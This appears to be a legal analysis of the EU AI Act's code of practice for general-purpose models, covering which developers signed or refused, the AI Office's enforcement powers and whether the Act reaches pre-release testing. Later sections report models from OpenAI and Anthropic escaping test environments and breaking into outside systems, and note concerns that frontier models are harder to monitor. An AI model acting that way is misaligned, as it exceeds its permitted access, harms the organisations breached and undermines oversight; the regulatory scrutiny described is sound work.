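A hypothetical company with 15 employees and an annual turnover of €4 million has trained a dense language model with 8 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 8 billion × 3 trillion = 1.44 × 10^23 FLOP. The model writes competently on many subjects, so it is a general-purpose model, but its training compute is about a seventieth of the systemic-risk threshold. The company sells access through an API and collects some of its training data with its own crawler.

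A company has the four duties of Article 53 whether or not it signs the code. The code's Model Documentation Form helps with the two documentation duties by setting out what to write. A company that doesn't sign can still use the form, but it should also report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. If it follows every measure in the code, a gap analysis comparing its measures with the code's would be easy to write, but the Commission would still expect the explanation.

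Signing has drawbacks too, but a firm with one model and a few dozen business customers can manage the record-keeping, customers' questions and rightsholders' complaints. The crawler needs a closer look before signing, because the company may have to change its software to recognise more opt-outs and discard data it had planned to use.

The size of the possible fine also favours signing. Three percent of the company's turnover is only €120,000, but the maximum fine is the higher of that figure and €15 million, which is nearly four times its annual turnover. A fine near the maximum would be unlikely for a documentation error by so small a firm, but signing may still help by counting as a mitigating factor.

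On balance, the company should sign the Transparency and Copyright chapters, unless it cannot follow the crawler rules. It has no reason to sign the Safety and Security chapter, because Article 55 does not apply to its model and it loses nothing by leaving the chapter out. A company planning a model above the threshold would have a reason to sign it, since it will soon need a way to show compliance with Article 55.

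If the same company released its model under a qualifying open-source licence, it would no longer need the two kinds of documentation, so the Transparency chapter would offer it little. The Copyright chapter would still be useful, and would be much easier to follow if the company bought all its data instead of crawling the web.

### A frontier developer that objects to one chapter

The developer planning a run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP has a harder choice if it accepts two chapters of the code but objects to the Copyright chapter. It objects because signatories must respect some opt-out protocols besides robots.txt, and it considers the list of qualifying protocols too uncertain to build a crawler around.

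The developer could still sign all three chapters, even if it has reservations. Kroet reported that Google signed while warning that the Act and the code risked slowing AI in Europe. After signing, the developer could argue in the Taskforce for a narrow reading of which protocols qualify, but it would have to respect those that clearly do. If it ignored them, it would be in a worse position than a developer that had never publicly promised to respect them.

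Or the provider could sign only the Transparency chapter and the Safety and Security chapter, and show compliance with the copyright duty by other means. Its gap analysis might look like this.

| Measure in the Copyright chapter | The developer's practice | What it needs to explain |
|---|---|---|
| One policy document and a person responsible for it | The same | Nothing |
| No circumvention of paywalls, and no crawling of recognised piracy sites | The same | Nothing |
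| Respect for robots.txt and other qualifying protocols | Respects robots.txt, and lets rightsholders register other opt-outs on its website | Why this is enough to identify and respect reservations of rights |
| Safeguards against infringing outputs | A filter that blocks long passages copied from training data | How well the filter works, with test results |
| A contact and a complaints procedure | An online form that a lawyer monitors | How quickly it handles complaints |

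The AI Office would challenge the developer on the protocol row. Article 53 itself requires the policy to identify and respect reservations of rights. If a musician has reserved her rights through another machine-readable protocol and the crawler ignores it, the company's registration page may come too late, because her songs are already in the training data. The developer would then have to defend its practice under the Act, and possibly against a copyright claim, whether or not it had signed the code. It would have a much stronger case arguing that the protocol was too obscure to find than arguing that the code should not have mentioned it.

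A developer that objects only to the copyright chapter has little reason to refuse all three. It would have to justify its whole approach to systemic risk separately and might receive more requests to test its model, without gaining anything it wanted. Signing the other two chapters limits the dispute to copyright. The developer can add the copyright chapter at any time if the opt-out protocols become clearer.

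The calculation changes if the developer objects to the Safety and Security chapter instead, because that chapter covers much more work. For example, the chapter allows five days for the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, while Article 55 only requires it "without undue delay". A developer that wanted eight days to investigate would have to persuade the AI Office that the extra three days were not an undue delay.

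The developer would have a better argument for not using outside evaluators. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not mention independent testers, and the European Commission acknowledges that the evaluation industry is still developing. The developer could offer a well-documented internal team and give the AI Office direct access to the model. Some developers might prefer this arrangement, particularly if they already run a safety programme that differs from the code for reasons they can defend. But they would have to produce their own equivalents of the Framework and the Model Report, and the AI Office would have no agreed template for assessing them.

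The developer's notification is due by 25 January 2027, whether or not it signs the code. A company still deciding which chapters to sign should file the notification first, since it can sign later without missing a deadline.

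## Which developers declined to sign, and why

Meta is the only large developer known to have refused the code outright. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the rest. Many other companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and NVIDIA, have never appeared on the list of signatories, and none of them seems to have explained why. Their absence alone is weak evidence that they declined, because the European Commission lists only signatories that agree to be listed.

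The public summaries of training content that Article 53 requires are a useful second source. A company that publishes one accepts, at least in practice, that it is a provider with a model on the EU market. The provider also states on the form whether it has signed a code with commitments on copyright opt-outs. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, collects and grades these summaries in its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, and had found 80 by early December 2026.

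| Developer | Position on the code | Reason it has given | Summary in AIAL's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Refused | Legal uncertainty, and measures beyond the Act | Yes |
| xAI, now SpacexAI | Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | Copyright "over-reach", and harm to innovation | Yes |
| DeepSeek, ByteDance, Tencent, MiniMax | Not on the list | None found | Yes |
| Alibaba, Moonshot | Not on the list | None found | No |
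| NVIDIA, Adobe, Midjourney, Thinking Machines | Not on the list | None found | Yes |

### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code, eight days after the Commission published it. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes his complaint that the code creates "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers". He also objected to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". In a longer extract on the investors' site TipRanks, he argued that this overreach would throttle the development and deployment of AI models in Europe. Kaplan cited 44 large European businesses that had asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the rules.

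He did not say which measures he meant, so nobody outside Meta can check his claim against the commitments that troubled the company.

His point about legal uncertainty is only partly convincing. A company that refuses to sign the code still has to comply with Articles 53 and 55, which are much vaguer than the code, and has to persuade the AI Office that its own measures are enough. But a signatory makes dozens of detailed promises, and following the code is still not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company could reasonably prefer the vaguer legal duties to specific promises that a regulator can check.

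#### How Meta complies in 2026

Meta has apparently made no new policy statement on the code in 2026, but it answers "No" to the question about signing in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Muse Spark. The summary lists Meta's Irish subsidiary as the provider, which does not need an authorised representative because it is an EU company.

The next question on the form is how the provider respects opt-outs and which protocols it honours. Meta answers with a link to a page for web developers about its crawlers, and says it may update the page from time to time. Elsewhere in the form, Meta says its crawlers are designed to respect "standard web protocols", but doesn't name any. A publisher that opts out by some means other than robots.txt cannot tell from the form whether Meta will respect the opt-out.

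AIAL gives Meta's Muse Spark summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic, which signed all three chapters, gets the same grades for its Claude Opus 5 summary. On this one duty, Meta's refusal to sign has not led to visibly worse documentation than Anthropic's.

The summary covers only training data, so it does not show how Meta meets the safety duties of Article 55, or whether Muse Spark is subject to them. The model probably is, because Meta reports more than 10 trillion tokens each of text, of images and video, and of audio. Training on 30 trillion tokens once would exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold if the model had more than about 56 billion active parameters. This is an inference, since the summary does not give the parameter count.

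According to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, Meta is among the roughly 190 signatories of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which supports a different part of the Act. A general objection to voluntary EU codes therefore does not explain why Meta declined to sign the general-purpose AI code in 2025.

#### Has Meta withheld models from the EU?

Meta has withheld models from the EU, but mostly before the code existed. In July 2024, according to TechInformed, a Meta spokesperson said the company would not launch its coming Llama model, which could handle images and sound as well as text, in the EU. The spokesperson cited "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

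*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the research organisation GovAI, compared 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 with their availability in the United States. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies. The combined rate was 11%.

Data protection law appears to have been the main cause of the delays, especially where companies trained on personal data, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. Meta also delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in the United Kingdom, which has similar data protection law but no AI Act. These conclusions about cause are tentative because the researchers had only public sources, and the rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period, without enforcement.

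Meta has not visibly pulled back from Europe since refusing to sign. GovAI found that none of the four companies' public releases in the first five months of 2026 reached the EU late. Meta put Muse Spark on the EU market on 8 April 2026, and a second model followed on 7 July, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Image.

### xAI's partial signature

xAI explained its decision on 31 July 2025, in a statement reproduced in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's* (2025). The company said it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach.

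In its statement, xAI criticises both the Act and the code. The Act still requires documentation and a copyright policy from xAI, even though the company declined two of the code's chapters. xAI did not explain its objection to the Transparency chapter, which mainly requires a fairly short form. It accepted the safety chapter, which involves by far the most work, including outside evaluators and incident reports. Both xAI and Meta complain of overreach, but xAI accepted the safety commitments that Meta declined.

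SpaceX has since taken over xAI, and the provider now calls itself SpacexAI LLC. Its position on the code has not changed. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) of 8 July and SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) of 12 August both answer "No" to the question about a code with opt-out commitments. In September, the European Commission still listed xAI as a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter alone.

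The two filings differ in what they disclose about copyright. In July, xAI wrote that it respected opt-out signals and gave one example: it does not train on posts by users of the social network X who have opted out. In August, SpacexAI added that it follows instructions not to train on particular web content, and that it consults the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets when deciding which websites to exclude.

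This is close to what the Copyright chapter asks for, but less strict. A signatory must exclude every site on the official European lists, whereas SpacexAI uses an American list, and only as "a signal". The company gives no reason for the change, but the new version appeared ten days after enforcement began, which may explain the extra detail.

### Developers that are merely absent

#### Chinese developers

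DeepSeek has given no public reason for not signing, but it appears to have used the code's Model Documentation Form as a template for the technical document it published for its V4 models in April (DeepSeek, 2026). The document's headings, such as "Model dependencies", "Acceptable Use Policy" and "Technical means for model integration", closely follow the form.

DeepSeek V4 is available for download and through an API, and the company has published a training summary for it. AIAL gives that summary a D+ on both scales, among the lowest grades in the tracker.

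DeepSeek's duties depend on how much compute it used for training, which its document does not state. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. By the usual formula, it would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 34 trillion training tokens, or sooner if the company used much private synthetic data or reinforcement learning. If the model is below the threshold, its free and permissive licence would probably exempt DeepSeek from having to produce the documentation it has already written. If not, the company would have the full set of duties, including notifying the AI Office.

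Alibaba and Moonshot have not given reasons either, and neither appears in AIAL's tracker. Both very likely have models on the EU market. Alibaba Cloud offers its Qwen models as a service and, in a presentation at a Swiss university, named France and the Netherlands among the countries where it is adding data centres. Huxiu, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that European companies use Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi for some work, and that Siemens is building Qwen into its product-design software. Unless the two companies have clearly excluded the EU, they have the same duties as Meta or Mistral.

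Other Chinese companies have published summaries since the summer. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, when enforcement began. By December the tracker also listed summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that, in between, the Commission had written to more than 30 companies with questions about copyright, focusing on those that had published no summary or had ignored informal requests. It is not known whether the letters prompted the new summaries.

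In the Huxiu article, Zhang Ying argues that signing could draw Chinese developers into conflict with Chinese restrictions on sending the parameters of advanced models abroad, while staying out raises their costs in Europe and leaves them without a voice in how the rules develop. This is a commentator's theory, and it concerns the code on AI-generated content. The article also puts every advanced Chinese model with at least 70 billion parameters in the systemic-risk class, but the Act has no such rule. Training a dense 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold.

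#### American and European developers

NVIDIA, Adobe, Midjourney and the American start-up Thinking Machines have published training summaries but are not on the list of signatories. None is known to have publicly refused the code. AIAL gives NVIDIA's summary for its recent Nemotron models a B for transparency, higher than any grade it has given OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Some of the best summaries come from European developers that are not on the list either. The Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, received an A and an A+ for its model Apertus. Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs and the company Hugging Face also score well. Several of these developers publish their models openly, so the Transparency chapter would offer them little, and a public research group may see no advantage in signing a document meant mainly for large companies. This explanation is a guess, but the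 quality of their summaries is a good reason not to treat absence from the list as opposition.

### Does the code go beyond the Act?

A trade group for technology companies made the same claim as Meta. In a press release reported by Andrews, Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said the final code was still too prescriptive and exceeded the Act's scope. He thought the safety measures had improved during drafting but the provisions on opt-outs and copyright complaints had got worse. His objection is easier to test than Kaplan's because he identified specific provisions.

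| Measure in the code | Wording of the Act |
|---|---|
| Respect robots.txt and other qualifying opt-out protocols | Article 53: have a policy to identify and comply with reservations of rights, "including through state-of-the-art technologies" |
| Give rightsholders a contact and a way to complain | Article 53: no mention |
| Have independent outside evaluators test the model | Article 55: evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing; no mention of who does it |
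| Divide responsibility for risk among four roles | Article 55: assess and mitigate systemic risks; no mention of company structure |

#### Opt-outs and complaints

The objection is weak as applied to copyright opt-outs, because the Act requires providers to identify reservations of rights. Its reference to "state-of-the-art technologies" also suggests that lawmakers expected providers to look for opt-outs in more than a single long-established file format.

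The complaints procedure more clearly adds to what Article 53 requires. The law firm Taylor Wessing summarises the copyright duty as a policy for complying with copyright law, particularly opt-outs, and that wording does not require a company to accept complaints from the public. A provider that handled opt-outs perfectly but had no complaints form would be hard to fault under Article 53 alone, although one could argue that a policy is inadequate without a way to report mistakes.

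The law firm A&O Shearman points out that following the Copyright chapter is not the same as complying with EU copyright law, which national and EU courts interpret. This supports Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty more than his complaint about scope.

#### Outside evaluators

The critics have the stronger textual argument on outside evaluation. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a chart the law firm Hogan Lovells published before the code, lists model evaluation with adversarial testing among the duties for models with systemic risk, but does not list outside testers. Recital 114 of the Act presents "internal or independent external testing" as alternatives. The code requires outside testing, with limited exceptions.

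The code's defenders can reply that Article 55 requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art, and that good practice includes testing by people with no stake in the result. That is a sensible argument for independent testing. But if a developer hasn't signed, the AI Office would have to show that its internal testing falls short of the state of the art, whereas a signatory has already accepted the need for independent testing.

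#### Risk roles inside the company

The code divides responsibility among four roles, a division that does not appear in Article 55. The Act's preamble supports only the general idea: Recital 114 gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of how a provider might manage systemic risk.

In October 2026 the European Commission published a legal analysis of how to interpret this commitment. The analysis relied on the ordinary wording, the surrounding law, the purpose of the measure and the principle of proportionality, and compared the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries. The need for such an analysis fifteen months after the code appeared is some evidence for Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty. But the analysis also shows a way to reduce that uncertainty, and a company can cite proportionality to argue for a lighter arrangement.

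#### The Commission's answer

The Commission maintains that the code helps providers meet existing duties and cannot extend them. Andrews reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, added that AI companies and other stakeholders had helped to design the code and that it was "aligned with their needs". The first point is a good legal answer because signing is voluntary, so an extra measure binds only companies that choose to accept it. Article 56 also calls for codes that set out measures and procedures for managing systemic risk, and a code that only repeated Article 55 would be of no use.

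If the AI Office expects non-signatories to comply with all three chapters another way, as Mätzler describes, any measure in the code that the Act does not require becomes in practice the standard for everyone, including companies that rejected it. A company in Meta's position could then fairly say that the code reaches beyond its signatories. So far no public decision shows the AI Office faulting a provider for omitting a measure found only in the code.

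Several members of the European Parliament think the code falls short of the Act. Axel Voss wrote in a letter from a group of them that it narrows the Act's scope and creates legal uncertainty. Kaplan used the same phrase, "legal uncertainty", to make the opposite complaint. Both criticisms can be right because they concern different measures. The code adds outside evaluators and a complaints procedure that the Act's articles do not mention, but it also lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable and how much to publish.

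### The call for a pause

Kaplan's post came during a wider campaign against the timetable. He named Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and the bank BNP among the companies behind the letter to the Commission. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that some European AI companies, including Mistral, had asked for a two-year delay of the Act, but the Commission refused.

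The letter supports Meta's position less than Kaplan suggested. Its signatories asked for more time before the Act applied, which is different from rejecting a voluntary code. Most of the companies he named are also better known for using AI models than for developing them. Some of the code's commitments benefit such companies by entitling businesses that build on a model to information about it.

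Mistral asked for a delay and did not get one, but still signed all three chapters of the code within weeks. The EU later postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, so the campaign for a delay partly succeeded for companies like Siemens and Airbus, but it changed nothing for model developers.

### Why others signed

Google's reasons for signing are the best documented, though it shared much of Meta's criticism. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google hoped that the code, "as applied", would give Europeans access to secure, first-rate AI tools, and said AI could add 8%, or €1.4 trillion a year, to Europe's economy by 2034. It thought the final code was better than the early drafts but still worried that the Act and the code would slow AI in Europe. Kroet reports that Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, wrote the post.

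Google and Meta therefore drew different conclusions from similar worries. The phrase "as applied" suggests that Google expected to influence how the AI Office would use the code, which is easier from inside the Signatory Taskforce. This interpretation rests on a short phrase, but it fits Google's record of commenting throughout the drafting.

About a week before Meta refused to sign the code, OpenAI announced that it would. According to The Decoder, the company regarded the code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in the region. On 31 July, just before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its work on safety, security and transparency matches the code.

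Anthropic had not stated a position when Meta refused to sign, but two weeks later it was on the first list of signatories, along with Microsoft. Early news reports don't give either company's reasons for signing, or Mistral's. After the Commission refused a delay, Mistral had to comply from August 2025 whether or not it signed, and signing was probably the cheaper way for a company of its size to do so.

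Signing may also have been less of a burden on these companies than the length of the code suggests. AIAL lists 46 models that, in its preliminary view, need a training summary but for which it could find none. All of them come from signatories, and they include Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The list is of limited use for comparing signatories with other developers, because AIAL has apparently not yet checked Alibaba's or Moonshot's models, and some of the 46 may be versions of models that already have a summary. Even so, signing has not ensured that a company publishes its training summaries, the only document that the Act requires every provider to make public.

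### Other explanations for refusing

Commentators have inferred motives beyond those Meta and xAI stated. Neither company has confirmed any of the explanations below.

Meta's open release of its models may have added to its reluctance to sign, but it can't be the whole reason. Meta built its position in AI on Llama, whose parameters anyone can download. Some of the code's safety commitments are awkward for such a model, because a developer cannot easily monitor how people use a copy on their own computers or withdraw it after an incident. But the code makes allowances for open models, and Google, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM and OpenAI signed it even though they have also released models with downloadable parameters.

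Some developers may have declined to sign for fear of copyright lawsuits, since a company that promises to respect opt-outs and then fails to do so could give evidence to the next publisher that sues it. This motive is more plausible for xAI, whose statement singles out copyright, than for Meta, which objected to the code in general. Yet the companies that signed face similar lawsuits. As AIAL notes, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic signed the Copyright chapter weeks later. Refusing to sign also does not prevent lawsuits, since copyright law applies with or without the code.

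US trade politics does not explain why Meta declined to sign when Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. The US government has criticised European technology rules, so any of these American companies might have expected its support in a dispute with Brussels. Kaplan appealed to European businesses and did not, in the published extracts, mention Washington.

Meta's Llama models were on the EU market before August 2025, so the company had until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. Refusing to sign the code in July 2025 therefore had few immediate consequences for Meta. The later deadline does not apply to Muse Spark, which was released in April 2026. Meta lists no earlier model on which Muse Spark depends, which suggests a new training run. Meta now has to defend its own compliance measures for a current product, but it can still sign the code if defending them becomes harder than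 accepting it.

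## What the AI Office has done since enforcement began

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to compel answers and changes that it could previously only request. By 6 December it had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies and had pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for details of incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. No official model evaluations, orders to change a model, or fines had become public by then.

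### From questions to fines

The European Commission describes its "first tool of choice" as technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office informally discusses with providers how they assess and reduce systemic risks. It said before August that it would continue and perhaps intensify these talks, and use its formal powers where the talks were not enough.

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand the documentation that providers keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for mistakes.

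The AI Office can also test a model after consulting the AI Board. Article 92 allows this when a provider's answers are insufficient to judge compliance, or when the office wants to investigate a model classified as having systemic risk. The office therefore has to question the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model before testing it, but can go straight to testing a model with systemic risk, for instance after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

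Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can order a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before ordering a provider to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must have carried out an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal only has to meet the general condition that a measure be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the Act could let the Commission take a model off the market with less preparation than it needs to order a better safeguard, although a court would probably expect it to try the milder measure first. A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter.

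Fines are the last resort. Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act, failed to answer a request or answered it misleadingly, refused access to a model, or ignored a required measure.

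When the Commission sets a fine, the Act requires it to take account of commitments the provider made in a code of practice, but does not require it to reduce the fine. The guidelines state only that it may treat those commitments as a mitigating factor. If the provider appeals, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The procedural rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out how evaluations and fining procedures work. The European Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

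The rules let the Commission ask for more than ordinary API access, including access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the full access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs of what the testers do, which makes it harder for the company to learn which dangers the regulator is looking for and prepare the model for those tests.

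If the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they had contracts with one in the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The Commission will probably need that flexibility, since few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models and many of them work for developers.

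A case that might end in a fine runs as follows:

1. The Commission opens proceedings. It can send questions and test the model before this step.
2. It sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.
3. The provider can ask to see the file. It receives the documents cited in the findings with other parties' secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and experts can see nearly all the rest without redactions, but may not pass it on to the company.
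4. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case, for example if a provider breaks a binding commitment or the model's risks change significantly.

The regulation sets no deadline for the whole investigation.

In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only evidence that appears at first sight to show an infringement (a prima facie finding) and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This may be the Commission's fastest way to stop a dangerous release, but it may also be the easiest of its powers to challenge, because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures and a provider could argue that an implementing regulation cannot add them.

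The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the conduct if it was continuous. If the developer that should have notified the Commission by 4 October 2027 files on 1 March 2028, and the delay counts as continuous conduct, the period runs until 1 March 2033. A request for information on 1 June 2030 would start a new five-year period, ending on 1 June 2035. Further steps could extend the period again, but not beyond 1 March 2038, ten years after the late filing, not counting any time the case spends in court.

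### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports. The Commission has not named the recipients. Borak (2026), a reporter for the news service MLex, cites a spokesman who said the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received one, and none answered immediately.

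Copyright was the most common subject. According to Euractiv, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives the same number for all the requests combined and reports that they mostly concerned safety and copyright. Both accounts can be right if nearly every recipient was asked about copyright.

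Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Commissioner Virkkunen described to Euractiv what the Commission wanted to know from developers of the most advanced models:

- how they protect a model and its physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal it;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
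- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The question about evaluators is relevant to the dispute over whether the code goes beyond the Act. If the AI Office asked it of a company that had not signed the code, that would be an early sign that the office judges all companies by the code. The recipients have not been named, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

Some leading developers received no questions about security. Virkkunen said the Commission had already been in close contact with them over the previous months.

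The word "simple" in the title probably comes from EU competition law, where a company can leave a simple request unanswered without being fined, but the Commission can follow it with a binding one. According to Euractiv, the Commission would likewise send a second request under the AI Act before fining a company for not answering. Article 101 does not distinguish between simple and binding requests, so a provider would be unwise to treat the first letter as optional.

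### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had got out of a test environment. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar incident that Google reported in September, and Borak mentions Meta as another developer with such problems.

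OpenAI had already notified the EU under the Act of the Hugging Face breach, according to Euractiv. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had judged the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient and sent formal requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews account and quotes Virkkunen, who told a summit in Dublin that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. She had listed the same subjects in August, so part of the October news may describe the earlier letters.

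By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more. Uuk, citing the news outlet Rapporteur, reports that it wanted to know:

- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response.

It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, which suggests that it did not yet have a full account of the basic facts.

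On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expected the investigations to open as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Nothing had changed publicly by 6 December.

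Opening proceedings would give the Commission few new tools, because it can already question the companies and test their models. Doing so would mainly show that the Commission considers a fine possible. The companies could still avoid a fine, for example by offering commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

### Does the Act apply before release?

It is legally unsettled whether these cases can end in a fine, because the incidents happened during tests and the Act exempts some research and testing. Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies here.

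The Act has two relevant exemptions. Article 2(6) covers models that a developer builds and uses for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, describes this exemption as narrow, and a company testing a future product would struggle to qualify. Article 2(8) is the more serious obstacle for the Commission. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" from the Act until someone places the model on the market or puts it into service.

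#### The case for exempting the tests

The wording of Article 2(8) favours the developers. A security test of an unreleased model is a testing activity, and the provision makes no exception for tests that go wrong. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, goes further and counts pre-training and later training as exempt, although it sees uncertainty about general-purpose models that companies use internally. If this reading is right, a break-in during such a test may violate other laws, such as computer crime laws, but not the AI Act.

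The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test with a route to the live internet counts as such testing. This argument seems weak, because the term in the Act refers to a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and neither company planned for its models to attack anyone.

#### The case for applying the Act

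The Commission can point to duties that would make no sense if the Act did not apply before release, especially notification, which is usually due before training starts. Its 2024 questions and answers list notification among the duties that concern the development phase. A provider also cannot assess and reduce a model's risks in time for release unless it starts earlier. On this view, Article 2(8) protects the freedom to experiment, but a company preparing a model for the EU market must still manage the experiment's risks. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

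A developer could accept the early notification duty but argue that the safety duties begin only at release. A court could agree, because Article 52 expressly refers to a requirement that "will be met" and Article 55 has no such wording. That would weaken the Commission's case, since its questions about the incidents concern risk assessment and security under Article 55. The Commission would then have to rely on its non-binding guidelines, under which the safety duties apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, even during training.

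#### Why the model's release date matters

The answer may differ from one model to another.

| The model at the time of the incident | If the Act exempts all testing before release | If safety duties begin before release |
|---|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | The Act applies | The Act applies |
| Unreleased, but released later | The Act does not apply to the incident | The Act applies |
| Never released in the EU | The Act does not apply | The Act applies, if at all, only while the provider intends to release the model |

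Article 2(8) does not apply to the first row, because it covers only testing before a model reaches the market. The guidelines treat one pre-training run as one model, so an experimental version of a model already on sale would also count as on the market and fall in that row.

The last row shows a weakness in the law. Suppose the developer planning a September 2027 release finds in July that its model has broken into another company's network during a test. If it cancels the release, it can argue that the model was always just a research project, even though it notified the Commission in January. Developers are more likely to shelve a model after a serious incident, so the Act could stop applying to the cases where the most harm was done. Keeping such a model off the market is arguably the law's purpose, but it does not help the company whose network the model has already entered.

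Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may escape the duty. The details of each case matter, and it is unclear from public accounts exactly which of the models were on the EU market during the tests. Nobody outside the companies and the Commission can therefore place the incidents in the table with confidence.

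Both companies have signed the code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers testing during development. The Commission can fine a provider only for breaking the Act or disobeying a request made under it, so their signatures do not settle the question. Still, a company that promised to manage risks during development would find it awkward to argue that the regulator has no right to ask how it did so.

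The Commission's reading fits the structure of the Act better when a company plans to put the model on the market, because early notification would achieve little if the safety duties began only at release. That reading is much harder to reconcile with the exemption when the company never meant to sell the model. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and a case could take years to reach it.

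### Staff and expertise

Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Virkkunen gave the figure when asked, apparently by a member of the European Parliament, how many officials dealt with advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Revelations about Anthropic's model Mythos had prompted the question.

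Epoch AI's mid-2025 list already included 33 models at or above the systemic-risk threshold, so the office had little more than one safety official for each. Those officials also have to read providers' reports, hold compliance dialogues and follow up on incidents. A full evaluation with employee-level access could occupy several of them for weeks.

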